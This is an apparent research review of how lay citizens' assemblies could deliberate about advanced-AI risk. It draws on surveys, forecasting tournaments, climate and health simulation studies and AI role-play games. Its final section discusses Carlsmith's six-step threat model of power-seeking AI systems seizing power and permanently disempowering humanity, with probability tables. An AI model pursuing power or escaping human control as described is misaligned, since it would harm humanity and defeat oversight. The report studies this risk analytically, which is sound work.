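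The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest answer. If 46 people had chosen 40–60% or lower, and two of them then moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, the median would jump by 20 points while the mean rose by less than half a point. The actual mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

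People who were less familiar with the subject were more likely to change their answer. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
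| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row amounts to two people, too few to draw a conclusion from. The rest of the pattern is clearer, but we would expect it whether or not the argument is sound. Someone who starts at 50% and hears evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't should move to 67%, while someone who had already taken that evidence into account shouldn't move. But a merely persuasive talk would also affect newcomers most, since they wouldn't know the standard replies. An equally able sceptic might well have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

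Without a control group, the effect of the event cannot be separated from the effect of answering the same survey twice within about an hour. Respondents may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the argument were more likely to skip the second, the people who answered both would look more convinced than the whole audience was. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, although the paper discloses its limits and reports the experts who moved the other way.

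Self-selection is a bigger problem. Before anyone spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not representative of the public, and an assembly chosen by lot might respond quite differently.

The assumption that nobody impedes the companies makes the estimates hard to compare with others. Someone might put the risk at 60% if nobody intervenes and at 10% if governments do. If they think the two scenarios are equally likely, their overall estimate is 35%. The 5% median in the researcher survey that Kauk reanalysed came from a question without this assumption, so the audience and the researchers may disagree less than the figures suggest.

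### Why a higher estimate is not better understanding

The Harvard survey measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was and how sure they felt, but it didn't test whether they could explain why one might happen. Two people could both move from 30% to 70%, one because they now understood how training might give a system goals that nobody chose, and the other because Soares seemed clever and calm. The survey would record the same change for both. Because nobody knows the true probability, it also couldn't show whether their estimates had become more accurate.

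On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and by 0.80 among people with little previous knowledge. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. They consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs, but it is also consistent with ordinary persuasion. A newcomer who learned how widely researchers disagree might reasonably have ended the evening less confident.

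The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a project in 2023 with nearly the opposite result. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

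The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with the small drop in the worried group. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

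Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a failure to understand each other. They disagreed partly about timing. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median estimate of 40% and the sceptics 30%. They also started from different views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

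The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might narrow their disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. This suggests that an assembly shouldn't count on one more expert witness or test result to resolve the disagreement.

The organisers picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and most already had firm views, so their reluctance to change their estimates is weak evidence of how a panel of lay people would respond. It does fit the Harvard pattern, in which familiar arguments changed few people's views. Most members of an assembly on advanced AI would be new to the subject, and their estimates could depend heavily on which witness spoke well. Organisers could learn more by checking whether members can explain both witnesses' views than by measuring how much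 their estimates changed.

People may not need to agree closely on the odds to agree on policy, as in the earlier licensing example. One sceptic in the forecasting project said that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some people would rather leave extinction out of the discussion because they fear it distracts from harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, for example, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now.

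*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

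The experiments were large and preregistered (the researchers committed to their plan in advance), so they are strong evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds. But reading headlines is very different from deliberating for four days. Even if worrying about one risk doesn't reduce worry about another, an assembly has limited time, and a day spent on loss of control leaves less time to discuss jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

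Campaigners have a different reason to avoid the subject: it may not get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

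This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but doesn't measure how much each one persuades people. A theme in last place might still persuade many people. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can also drag down the average, as one about a chatbot therapist did considerably for the mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for campaigning organisations, offer plausible explanations that the message test didn't examine: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

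The result is useful to someone writing a petition, but much less useful to the organiser of an assembly, whose members have already turned up and don't need mobilising. Whether a message stirs people also doesn't reliably show whether they understand it.

Organisers' wording can also determine what members think about. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents who heard about the Hugging Face incident brought up *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. Engagious acknowledges that the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted these references. Members would probably discuss the same incident differently if an organiser introduced it as a failure of computer security.

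### How to measure comprehension

Medical researchers have already worked on this problem. *Mammography screening* describes a Danish deliberative poll on whether to continue a national breast cancer screening programme. The researchers tested knowledge with 13 questions, some about concepts and some about numbers. They also measured whether people could form an opinion, how stable it was, and whether their opinions were consistent with one another. The researchers could measure all of this without deciding whether screening is a good idea.

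For advanced AI, the knowledge questions would need answers that both worried and sceptical witnesses accept. A question about the probability of catastrophe would be unsuitable, but one about researchers' estimates of it would work. For instance, members could judge whether a median estimate of 5% means that most researchers gave an answer close to 5%. It doesn't, because about half gave 5% or less and the rest could have given any higher figure. Other questions could cover how developers train a model, or what a particular safety test found.

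The researchers could correct for guessing by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer on four-option questions. Someone with eight right answers, three wrong ones and two "don't knows" would score 7 out of 13, while someone who guessed every time would score about zero. Members could also say how sure they are of each answer. If they are 80% sure on average but right only 60% of the time, they are overconfident, and comparing these results with their answers at the start would show whether the process caused the overconfidence or failed to correct it.

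Testing members on facts isn't enough, because a member could learn them all and still not know why people disagree. A harder test is to ask each member to write the best case for the view they reject. Judges who hold that view would then read the member's case alongside one written by a supporter, without knowing which is which. If the judges identify the supporter's case only about half the time, the member understands the position well enough to argue it as its supporters do. Members would have to write in the room, without a chatbot.

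Participants' estimates should also be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10% can't sensibly put the chance by 2100 at 5%, since the longer period includes the shorter one. And extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or a permanent loss of power. Researchers can also check whether people give the same answer when the question's format changes, for example from percentages ("5%") to frequencies ("1 in 20").

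If half the members get one wording and half get the other, a typical assembly is too small for this check to be reliable. With 90 members whose estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the two halves could differ by 12 points by chance. Asking the same members both versions on different days and comparing each person's two answers would be better.

The timing of the surveys also affects what a study can measure. In the October 2026 experiment reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers surveyed people after they thought about a policy alone and again after a discussion in groups of three. They randomly assigned people to watch an irrelevant video, reflect without help, or reflect with an AI tool, and 1,173 people completed the study in full groups. The first survey isolates the effect of reflection. In an assembly, surveying members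 after the briefing and again after discussion could separate what they learn from the briefing from what they learn from one another. Estimating the effect of discussion properly would also require some people who read the briefing but don't discuss it.

Finally, researchers should test both participants and controls again several months later. Suppose participants get 45% of the questions right before an assembly, 65% just after it and 58% six months later, while the controls go from 45% to 48% and then 52% because AI has been in the news. Without the controls, researchers would measure a lasting gain of 13 points. Compared with the controls, the assembly's effect was 17 points at first and only 6 after six months. Most of the initial effect would have disappeared, because participants had forgotten what they learned or the controls had learned it without attending.

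## Whether simplified models help: evidence from climate, energy and statistics

Web searches in early December 2026 found no controlled test of whether a simplified model helps lay people deliberate about AI.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), an online experiment on urban planning, randomly varied how participants learned about a project that was new to them, checked what they retained, and gave them a language model to discuss it with. The format affected both what people remembered and how they used the language model. The format of an assembly's briefing probably matters too, but an organiser can't conclude from this whether a simulation model would work better than a well-made leaflet.

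Researchers in climate, energy, health and statistics have directly tested whether simplified models help lay people reason. People can pay attention to a model, trust it or change their preferences after using it without understanding the issue any better. So a claim that a model "worked" means little unless we know which of these effects the researchers measured.

### The error that models are meant to cure

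If 10 litres of water a minute flow into a bath and 5 drain out, the bath gains 5 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 7 litres a minute cuts the inflow by 30%, but the bath still gains 2 litres a minute. It stops filling only when the inflow falls to 5 litres a minute.

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere in the same way. Emissions are the tap, and the plants and oceans that absorb the gas are the drain. Emissions are about twice the amount absorbed, so the concentration keeps rising even if emissions hold steady.

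In experiments that Sterman and Booth Sweeney describe in *Public Understanding of Global Warming*, people often chose paths for greenhouse gas emissions or concentrations that violate the conservation of matter. Many thought that keeping emissions near current levels would stabilise the climate, or that temperatures would start to fall as soon as emissions did. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) connects this error with public complacency, since waiting to see how bad things get would be a reasonable policy if a small cut in emissions were enough.

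Education offers limited protection against this error. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) report in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* that between 6% and 44% of participants solved the climate version of the problem in repeated studies, which included master's students at MIT. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* gives household examples of problems with the same structure, such as a bank balance, and notes that people with strong mathematical backgrounds struggle with them too. The size of the error depends partly on how researchers ask about it, and Browne, Newell and Compston (2013) warn that tests of students' ideas about cause and effect need careful design.

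Sterman, quoted in Jones (2008), suggested bathtub analogies and interactive "flight simulators" as remedies. Xie and colleagues report that the analogies produced only minor improvements on the climate problem, and that most other remedies failed. A university course in system dynamics, the study of stocks and flows, did better, but it takes more time than an assembly has.

### A climate negotiation with a simulator

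The World Climate role-play is a fairer test of a simulator, because participants have a reason to care about its output. They represent parties to UN climate talks, such as China or the European Union, and negotiate pledges to cut emissions. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that runs in about a second, and shows everyone the projected warming. After the first round, it tends to be well above the 2 °C goal, often about 3.3 °C. In many sessions, participants see global emissions peak and decline slightly while the atmospheric concentration keeps rising. They ask why, the facilitator explains the carbon bathtub, and they negotiate again.

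Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed people before and after 39 of these sessions in eight countries. The sessions lasted from an hour and a half to three hours. Of the 794 people who answered a question about accumulation both times, 33% got it right before the session and 50% after. That is a large gain on a problem that most other teaching had done little to help with. Still, half got it wrong even though the second survey came within days, and sometimes minutes, of the session.

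The study had no control group, so the gain could have come from the simulator, the facilitator's explanation, the briefing papers or the arguments between delegations. Only 42% of the 2,042 participants returned usable surveys. But people who had to take part for an unrelated course gained about as much as volunteers, so enthusiasm for the subject doesn't explain the result.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues also found that the exercise worked for Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, a group more inclined to doubt climate science. Their share of right answers on accumulation rose from 30% to 52%, while that of Americans who favour regulation rose from 50% to 64%. The researchers report no statistically significant difference between the two groups afterwards, but they used a very strict threshold because they ran 104 tests. The remaining 12-point gap would be significant by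 the usual standard, so the exercise seems to have narrowed the gap rather than closed it.

Participants also came away more worried, more hopeful and more willing to act. Willingness to act tended to grow in people whose sense of urgency or hope grew, but it was not linked to gains in knowledge. This is encouraging for someone who wants to mobilise people, but a concern for the organiser of an assembly, because it suggests that an exercise can change what people want to do in ways that don't depend on what they have understood.

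World Climate also gives participants the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. The designers had good grounds for choosing this goal because governments had agreed on it. If the goal of an AI version were to prevent the loss of human control, players who doubted that the danger was real could take part only by pretending to agree.

### Ten minutes of talk, without a model

Xie and colleagues found a similar gain in comprehension without a simulator. They gave 141 staff and students at an Australian university a written explanation of how carbon dioxide accumulates, then asked which of four graphed emissions paths would stabilise it. Participants first answered alone and wrote down their reasons. They then had ten minutes to reconsider, either alone or in an online chatroom with one or three others, where they could also read one another's reasons.

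| Condition | Right alone, before | Right joint answer | Right alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 individuals | 38% | – | 38% |
| 20 pairs | 53% | 65% | 53% |
| 20 groups of four | 41% | 75% | 61% |

People who thought again alone did not improve, and 80% of them typed nothing. Members of the groups of four improved by 20 percentage points, even when they answered individually afterwards, compared with 17 points in World Climate. The two figures come from different questions and different people, so they don't show that discussion works better than a simulator. But because discussion alone can produce a gain of this size, a trial of a model needs a comparison group that talks for just as long without one.

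Fifteen of the 20 groups had at least one member who started with the right answer, and 13 of those 15 ended with it. Of the five groups in which nobody started with it, two found it. So discussion mostly spread knowledge that someone in the group already had, which suggests that a simulator would be most useful in groups where nobody has it.

Discussion works so well here because the problem has one right answer, and a member who sees it can demonstrate it to the others. An assembly on AI will face some questions like this, such as what follows if inspectors catch a third of dangerous systems. But members cannot settle whether inspectors would catch a third just by reasoning aloud.

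Giving the right answer also didn't predict which climate policy people preferred. This was a weak test, because everyone in the sample already favoured some action. The share who wanted immediate, significant action rose from 69% to 81% across the whole sample, including the people who had only sat and thought, so taking part may have been enough to change people's views.

### Learning the odds by watching outcomes

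Simulation can also help people understand probabilities. The strict test described earlier catches 95% of dangerous AI systems and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. If one system in 100 is dangerous, only about 3% of flagged systems are dangerous, though it is easy to assume the figure is 95%. Among 1,000 systems, the test would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones and 297 of the 990 safe ones.

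A simulator can present flagged systems one at a time and reveal whether each is dangerous. After 50 systems, the user will probably have seen only one or two dangerous ones, and won't need a formula to understand that most flagged systems are safe.

In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) tested this idea on seven well-known probability problems, including some of this type. Participants answered with and without the chance to watch simulated outcomes. When they could watch them, even people who knew little about statistics gave accurate answers, and many of them preferred to learn that way. A second experiment, in which people interpreted a statistical analysis before making an investment, had a similar result. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) later proposed that forecasters give decision-makers a simulation model to sample from, because it is unclear whether people understand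 forecasts presented as probability distributions.

This is probably the best evidence that simulation can improve comprehension, but it comes from problems with known answers. Hogarth and Soyer expect simulated experience to help when a description is hard to follow and the experience is "kind", meaning that it represents the real situation correctly. They expect people to be better off with the description when it is clear and the experience is misleading.

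Investment research shows that comprehension and preferences can change together. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes a tool that let students at a German university draw possible returns from a risky fund one at a time and watch the results build up in a chart. These students estimated the fund's expected return and the probability of a loss more accurately than students who read a description. They also put more of their money into the risky fund. A test of comprehension alone couldn't show whether they had been too cautious before or whether the tool made the risk feel more familiar than it should.

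### A clear table is hard to beat

Health researchers have compared simulations with good static material, and the results are much less favorable to simulations. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviewed 181 studies of graphics that show the chance of a disease, a side effect or another health event. Only 24 used animation or interaction, such as spinners that users could click, pictures of patients appearing one at a time, and charts that users adjusted or drew themselves. Overall, these 24 studies gave no strong evidence that animation or interaction improved comprehension, changed how people saw the risk or affected what they did about it, compared with static graphics. In some studies, people did worse with the interactive version.

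Two of the studies are particularly relevant to assemblies because they tested risk calculators. Users could change their own risk factors for bowel cancer or diabetes and see how their chance of getting the disease changed, much as an assembly member might change the number of inspectors in a simulation. Calculator users did not have a significantly more accurate sense of their risk than people who read similar information without a calculator.

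The review by Ancker and colleagues can be reconciled with Hogarth and Soyer's results. Simulated experience sometimes helped when researchers compared it with bare numbers, but mostly didn't when they compared it with a clear picture, such as 100 small figures with ten shaded. Simulations may therefore be useful mainly when the alternative is a bad explanation. However, the review covered only the communication of probabilities. A static picture can show a 10% chance well, but it is less suited to showing what happens when someone delays a decision by three years and two feedback loops compete.

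Two trials on strong opioids tested the same kind of comparison on professionals. Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, randomly gave 300 German pharmacists either a fact box, which is a table of benefits and harms, or an interactive simulation of the same figures. Both formats showed that 41 of 100 patients with long-term pain got relief from the drugs. Both groups initially estimated about 84 on average. Afterwards, the average was 67 with the fact box and 73 with the simulation. The fact box brought estimates closer to the correct figure, but both groups still overestimated the benefit by a wide margin, even though they had just seen the number.

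Nine months later, 133 of the pharmacists answered questions about how they advised patients, and those who had used the simulation reported a larger change. The simulation therefore seems to have changed behaviour more, even though pharmacists learned the figures less well from it, but the study was exploratory and relied on self-reports. In the companion trial, *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, general practitioners learned the figures about equally well from either format.

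### When a model changes minds

Simulations often appear most effective when researchers measure attitudes. In *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023) studied 1,255 German adults who were unsure about Covid-19 vaccination. Everyone received the same facts, either as text or as an interactive simulation. Of those who used the simulation, 32.6% came to view the vaccine's benefits and harms more favourably, compared with 18.0% of those who read the text. The difference in willingness to get vaccinated was smaller (19.5% against 15.3%).

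The simulation group started out more negative about the vaccine, so more of its members had room to become more positive, which may explain part of the first difference. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But they compared the simulation with text, not with a good chart, and did not test whether people had learned the actual risks.

*Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild* describes an experiment in which visitors to a public park learned how vaccination protects a whole community. Among people who weren't already certain to accept a new vaccine, willingness rose by 9.3 points on a 100-point scale after a virtual-reality game, and by 3.3 points after text and images. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* reports on a choose-your-own-story game about the future climate. British players felt more empathy than people who played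 a placebo game, but also more sadness, anxiety and anger. A story can evidently engage people without a simulation model, so even if members of an assembly enjoy a model and feel moved by it, that doesn't show that the modelling was worth the effort.

Health officials can count a shift towards vaccination as a success because strong evidence supports the vaccine. But experts disagree about whether pausing AI development is wise, so if a simulator made 15% more members favour a pause, an organiser couldn't say whether it had informed them or pushed them towards that view.

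The examples in a simulation tool can influence the choices people make with it. My2050, a simplified version of the British government's energy calculator, let members of the public set levels for things like wind power and home heating to reach a target for cutting emissions by 2050. In 2017 Christina Demski, Alexa Spence and Nick Pidgeon reported in *Nature Energy* that showing people preset example scenarios changed the scenarios they then built. People may have taken the examples as a guide to what a normal answer looked like.

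A slider's starting point could have a large effect in a session on AI. Suppose that every member would ideally choose a 12-month pause, but that people move the slider only halfway from its starting point to their real preference. A group will ask for six months if the slider starts at zero and 18 months if it starts at 24, so the modeller's choice of starting point can triple the answer. Organisers can easily check for this by giving different tables different starting points and comparing the results.

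In a 2019 experiment, Georgios Xexakis and Evelina Trutnevyte compared an interactive web tool with static material on scenarios for Switzerland's electricity supply in 2035. The results were mixed, and letting people operate the model did not reliably leave them better off than showing them its results. Choosing among energy scenarios is closer to AI policy than interpreting a medical probability is, because users have to weigh several technologies against one another.

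*Narrative visualizations* is more optimistic about interactive simulations, citing climate simulations that made people more concerned, but it also explains some of the failures. Some users don't explore, especially with too little or too much guidance, and others move the controls at random. In an assembly, a facilitator could reduce both problems by asking each table to predict what a change will do before anyone tries it. Something similar happens in World Climate when participants expect their pledges to achieve more than they do.

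### Trust, and who builds the model

People also have to decide whether to believe a model, and comprehension surveys reveal little about how they do it. Focus groups are more useful, although most lack a comparison group. In the 1990s, a European research project called ULYSSES held group discussions about climate change and energy use with residents of several cities, and let many of the groups work with computer models. The global models helped convey how large and slow the problem was. But participants often found these models remote from their own lives and wanted to see their own region. They also questioned the assumptions behind the results.

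In a 1999 study, the sociologist Steven Yearley examined how Sheffield residents judged a computer model of the city's air quality. They couldn't check the atmospheric chemistry, but they compared the model's assumptions about traffic and industry with what they had seen of local roads and factories. Their trust in the model also depended on how much they trusted the organisations that ran it and supplied its data.

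This is a sensible way for a non-specialist to judge a model, and it can expose errors. An air pollution model includes assumptions about how people drive and how honestly firms report their emissions, and residents may know more about these than the modeller does. Organisers therefore shouldn't try to maximise trust, since a good session would lower residents' trust in a model that leaves out a busy road.

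Residents of Pickering, a town in northern England that had flooded several times, worked with academics for about a year, starting from their own experience of the floods (Lane and colleagues, 2011, *Doing Flood Risk Science Differently*). The residents wanted to know whether holding water back upstream would protect the town, so they and the academics built a simple model to find out what a series of small earth barriers would do. A later flood scheme for the town included upstream storage.

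The residents could see every assumption in the model because they had argued about it, which largely solves the problem of giving people a finished model they cannot check. Their involvement also changed the model's purpose, since they added an option they cared about. Thompson's criticism of models suggests this remedy. But Pickering is one case without a comparison group, its participants had volunteered and had their homes at stake, and the work took a year, much longer than most assemblies last. In a weekend, an assembly on AI might revise one part of an existing model, such as the list of policies.

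### Which findings carry over to AI

The bathtub error carries over to AI almost unchanged, because it is a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose developers release 10 AI systems a month that need a safety inspection, and inspectors complete 5. If a law reduces releases to 7, the backlog still grows by 2 a month, or 24 a year, even though the reduction sounds like a big improvement. Members of an assembly can work this out on paper whether they think AI is dangerous or overrated.

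Nobody has a unit that measures both progress in AI capability and safety research. A bathtub model of the whole problem, with capability progress as the tap and safety research as the drain, would show the danger still rising by 2 after a cut in the inflow from 10 to 7. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would rest on an assumption that many experts reject, and a group that had just learned to solve the bathtub problem might accept it too easily.

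Exponential growth is a similar case. *Narrative visualizations* describes an experiment where interactive simulations of disease spread improved people's understanding and their trust in advice on social distancing. A capability score that doubles at regular intervals also grows exponentially. But during the pandemic, epidemiologists could measure how fast infections were doubling and knew what an infection could do to a patient, whereas experts dispute both how fast AI capability will grow and what harm a given level of it would bring.

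The results from World Climate are harder to transfer to AI. C-ROADS closely reproduces the climate record since 1850 and agrees well with the projections of much larger models. Users can change uncertain inputs, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but the conservation of matter is settled, so a facilitator can point to physics when correcting participants who misunderstand accumulation. The facilitator of a session on AI risk would have no comparable model to simplify and could often appeal only to the designer's assumptions.

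This also affects how researchers could measure success. Suppose one assembly uses a model in which licensing works, another uses a model in which it fails, and each takes a quiz based on its own model. Both could raise their scores from 33% to 50%, as in World Climate, while learning opposite things. A fairer quiz would ask only conditional questions, such as which of three policies does best if inspectors catch a third of dangerous systems. People who reject the model can still agree on the answers.

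Simulated experience transfers least well. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) explain in *Experience and description* that people learn badly from experience when their samples are small or when they learn in a different setting from the one they have to act in. Small samples are a severe problem when events are rare. In an example from *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a doctor whose vaccine causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing at least one seizure.

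An assembly would have the same problem. Suppose that a simulator gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that each of 90 members runs it 20 times. On average, about 32 members will never see a catastrophe, 34 will see one, 17 will see two, and seven will see three or more. Those who see none may leave thinking the danger is negligible, while those who see three or more may think it is at least 15%, a disagreement created by chance. The organisers could remove most of it by showing the combined results of all 1,800 runs on a screen, which would give a rate close to 5%.

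But even then, the members would only have worked out the number that somebody typed into the simulator. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes its field as "mute" about situations in which people have neither experience of a risk nor a valid description of it. Losing control of advanced AI is such a situation. A simulator can't supply the missing experience, and a member who has watched 20 simulated futures may find it harder to remember that nobody knows the odds.

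The lessons from Sheffield and Pickering are more promising, but only for part of the subject. No citizen has seen people lose control of an advanced AI system, so nobody can check a model of it against memory, as Pickering's residents could with a flood model. But such a model will also include assumptions about people, for example that staff check an AI system's advice before acting on it, or that employees report a dangerous fault to an inspector. A nurse who works night shifts and a former factory safety officer could tell the modellers a good deal about both.

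## What models of advanced AI can show a citizen, and where they mislead

An organiser who wants to give a panel a model of advanced AI can use an existing one. Researchers have published a risk calculation that fits on a postcard, several role-play games, a forecasting model with adjustable settings and a model of the world economy. They made most of these for officials or for one another, so a panel would be using tools designed for people who already know what the tools leave out.

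### Six steps to a catastrophe

The simplest tool needs only a pocket calculator. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers whether, by 2070, AI systems will seize power and cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future. These systems would outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

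Carlsmith divides the claim into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, reviewed the report and made his own quick estimates of the six probabilities.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
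| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the report still gives the original six figures, so a panel that copies them gets the old estimate. The first figure looks especially outdated. A panel member who thinks 95% is now more realistic for that figure, and accepts the other five, gets 7.5%.

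The table is most useful for finding where two people disagree. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for steps 3 and 5 alone, the total would rise from 5% to 27%. Step 3 is mostly a technical question, but step 5 depends partly on how governments would react to a disaster that did enormous damage without wiping out humanity. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Soares replies that Covid-19 was an equally clear warning about pandemics, and he expects the world to keep funding risky virus research. He also thinks that few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of killing everyone, so there may be no such warning. Lay people have watched governments respond to disasters all their lives, so they can reasonably have a view on at least how governments would react.

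Carlsmith set aside the question of what anyone could do about the risk, so a panel that agreed on an estimate of it would still not have compared licensing AI with pausing its development. His calculation also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

### The structure behind the number

The overall probability shrinks with each step multiplied in. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the six steps gets an overall probability of 53%. Someone who has no idea and says 50% each time gets 1.6% with six steps but 12.5% with three. Soares's main objection is that people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so the number of steps largely determines the answer.

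To see how much this matters, suppose an organiser asks about safety instead, and lists six conditions for a good outcome:

- Researchers find a way to control very capable systems.
- They find it in time.
- Every leading developer uses it.
- Tests catch the failures that remain.
- Nobody steals or leaks an unsafe system.
- Governments act on warnings.

If a member gives each of the six conditions what sounds like an optimistic 80% chance, again assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is only 26%. That seems to leave a 74% chance of disaster, though the same member might have accepted Carlsmith's estimate of 5% an hour earlier.

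Both calculations can be correct, because each gives only the chance that everything on its list happens. Catastrophe could arrive by a route that skips one of Carlsmith's steps, so Carlsmith describes the result as a lower bound. Humanity could also survive without all six safety conditions, for instance if AI turns out to be easy to control and nobody needs the tests. If the six conditions together are enough for safety, 26% is a lower bound on the chance of a good outcome, and the member can conclude that the risk is between 5% and 74%. This range is very wide, but it is a fairer summary than either number alone.

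In one rewording of the argument, Carlsmith states each step as a way for things to go well and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares points out that this doesn't answer the objection, because humanity still survives if any one of them happens. A real test would list several things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

Carlsmith's best defence is that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and merging the steps can hide this. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but this is a weak check, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep the figures consistent. Soares's estimates came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

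A less obvious problem is that members may forget to assume the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous one, each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, and in the safe one each has a 45% chance. Someone who considers each step separately will estimate 70% for each, and multiplying the six estimates gives 12%. The true chance of all six is 37%. If the first five steps have happened, we are almost certainly in the dangerous world, and the chance of the sixth is 94%. A facilitator can reduce this error by asking members to imagine that the first five steps have already happened before they estimate the last.

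Even a careful expert's inputs are unstable. Using low and high estimates for the steps, Carlsmith got overall risk estimates from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Playing out a race

Role-play avoids probabilities and has people make the decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to develop and how to deal with their rivals, while facilitators run the simulated world. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, says on its page *Intelligence Rising* that the designers wanted decision-makers to test their own assumptions. The game now has five versions, and the educational board game is probably the easiest for a panel to use.

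*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The facilitators reported that AI races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these then came under strain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal.

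These impressions come from people who know the game well, and they help convey what a session feels like, but they don't show what players learned. A facilitator can watch a team negotiate a treaty without knowing whether its members now understand why treaties fail or have only learned how to do well in the game. Avin also helped create Intelligence Rising, and designers tend to notice the lessons they built in. The researchers who studied World Climate at least surveyed players before and after the game.

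The 43 games are also weak evidence about the real world because their rules influence what happens. The designer of any such game has to decide how dangerous racing is, and in the earlier example that level of danger largely determined what the two labs did. If the designer sets the risk low, nearly every session will include a race, however many sessions are played.

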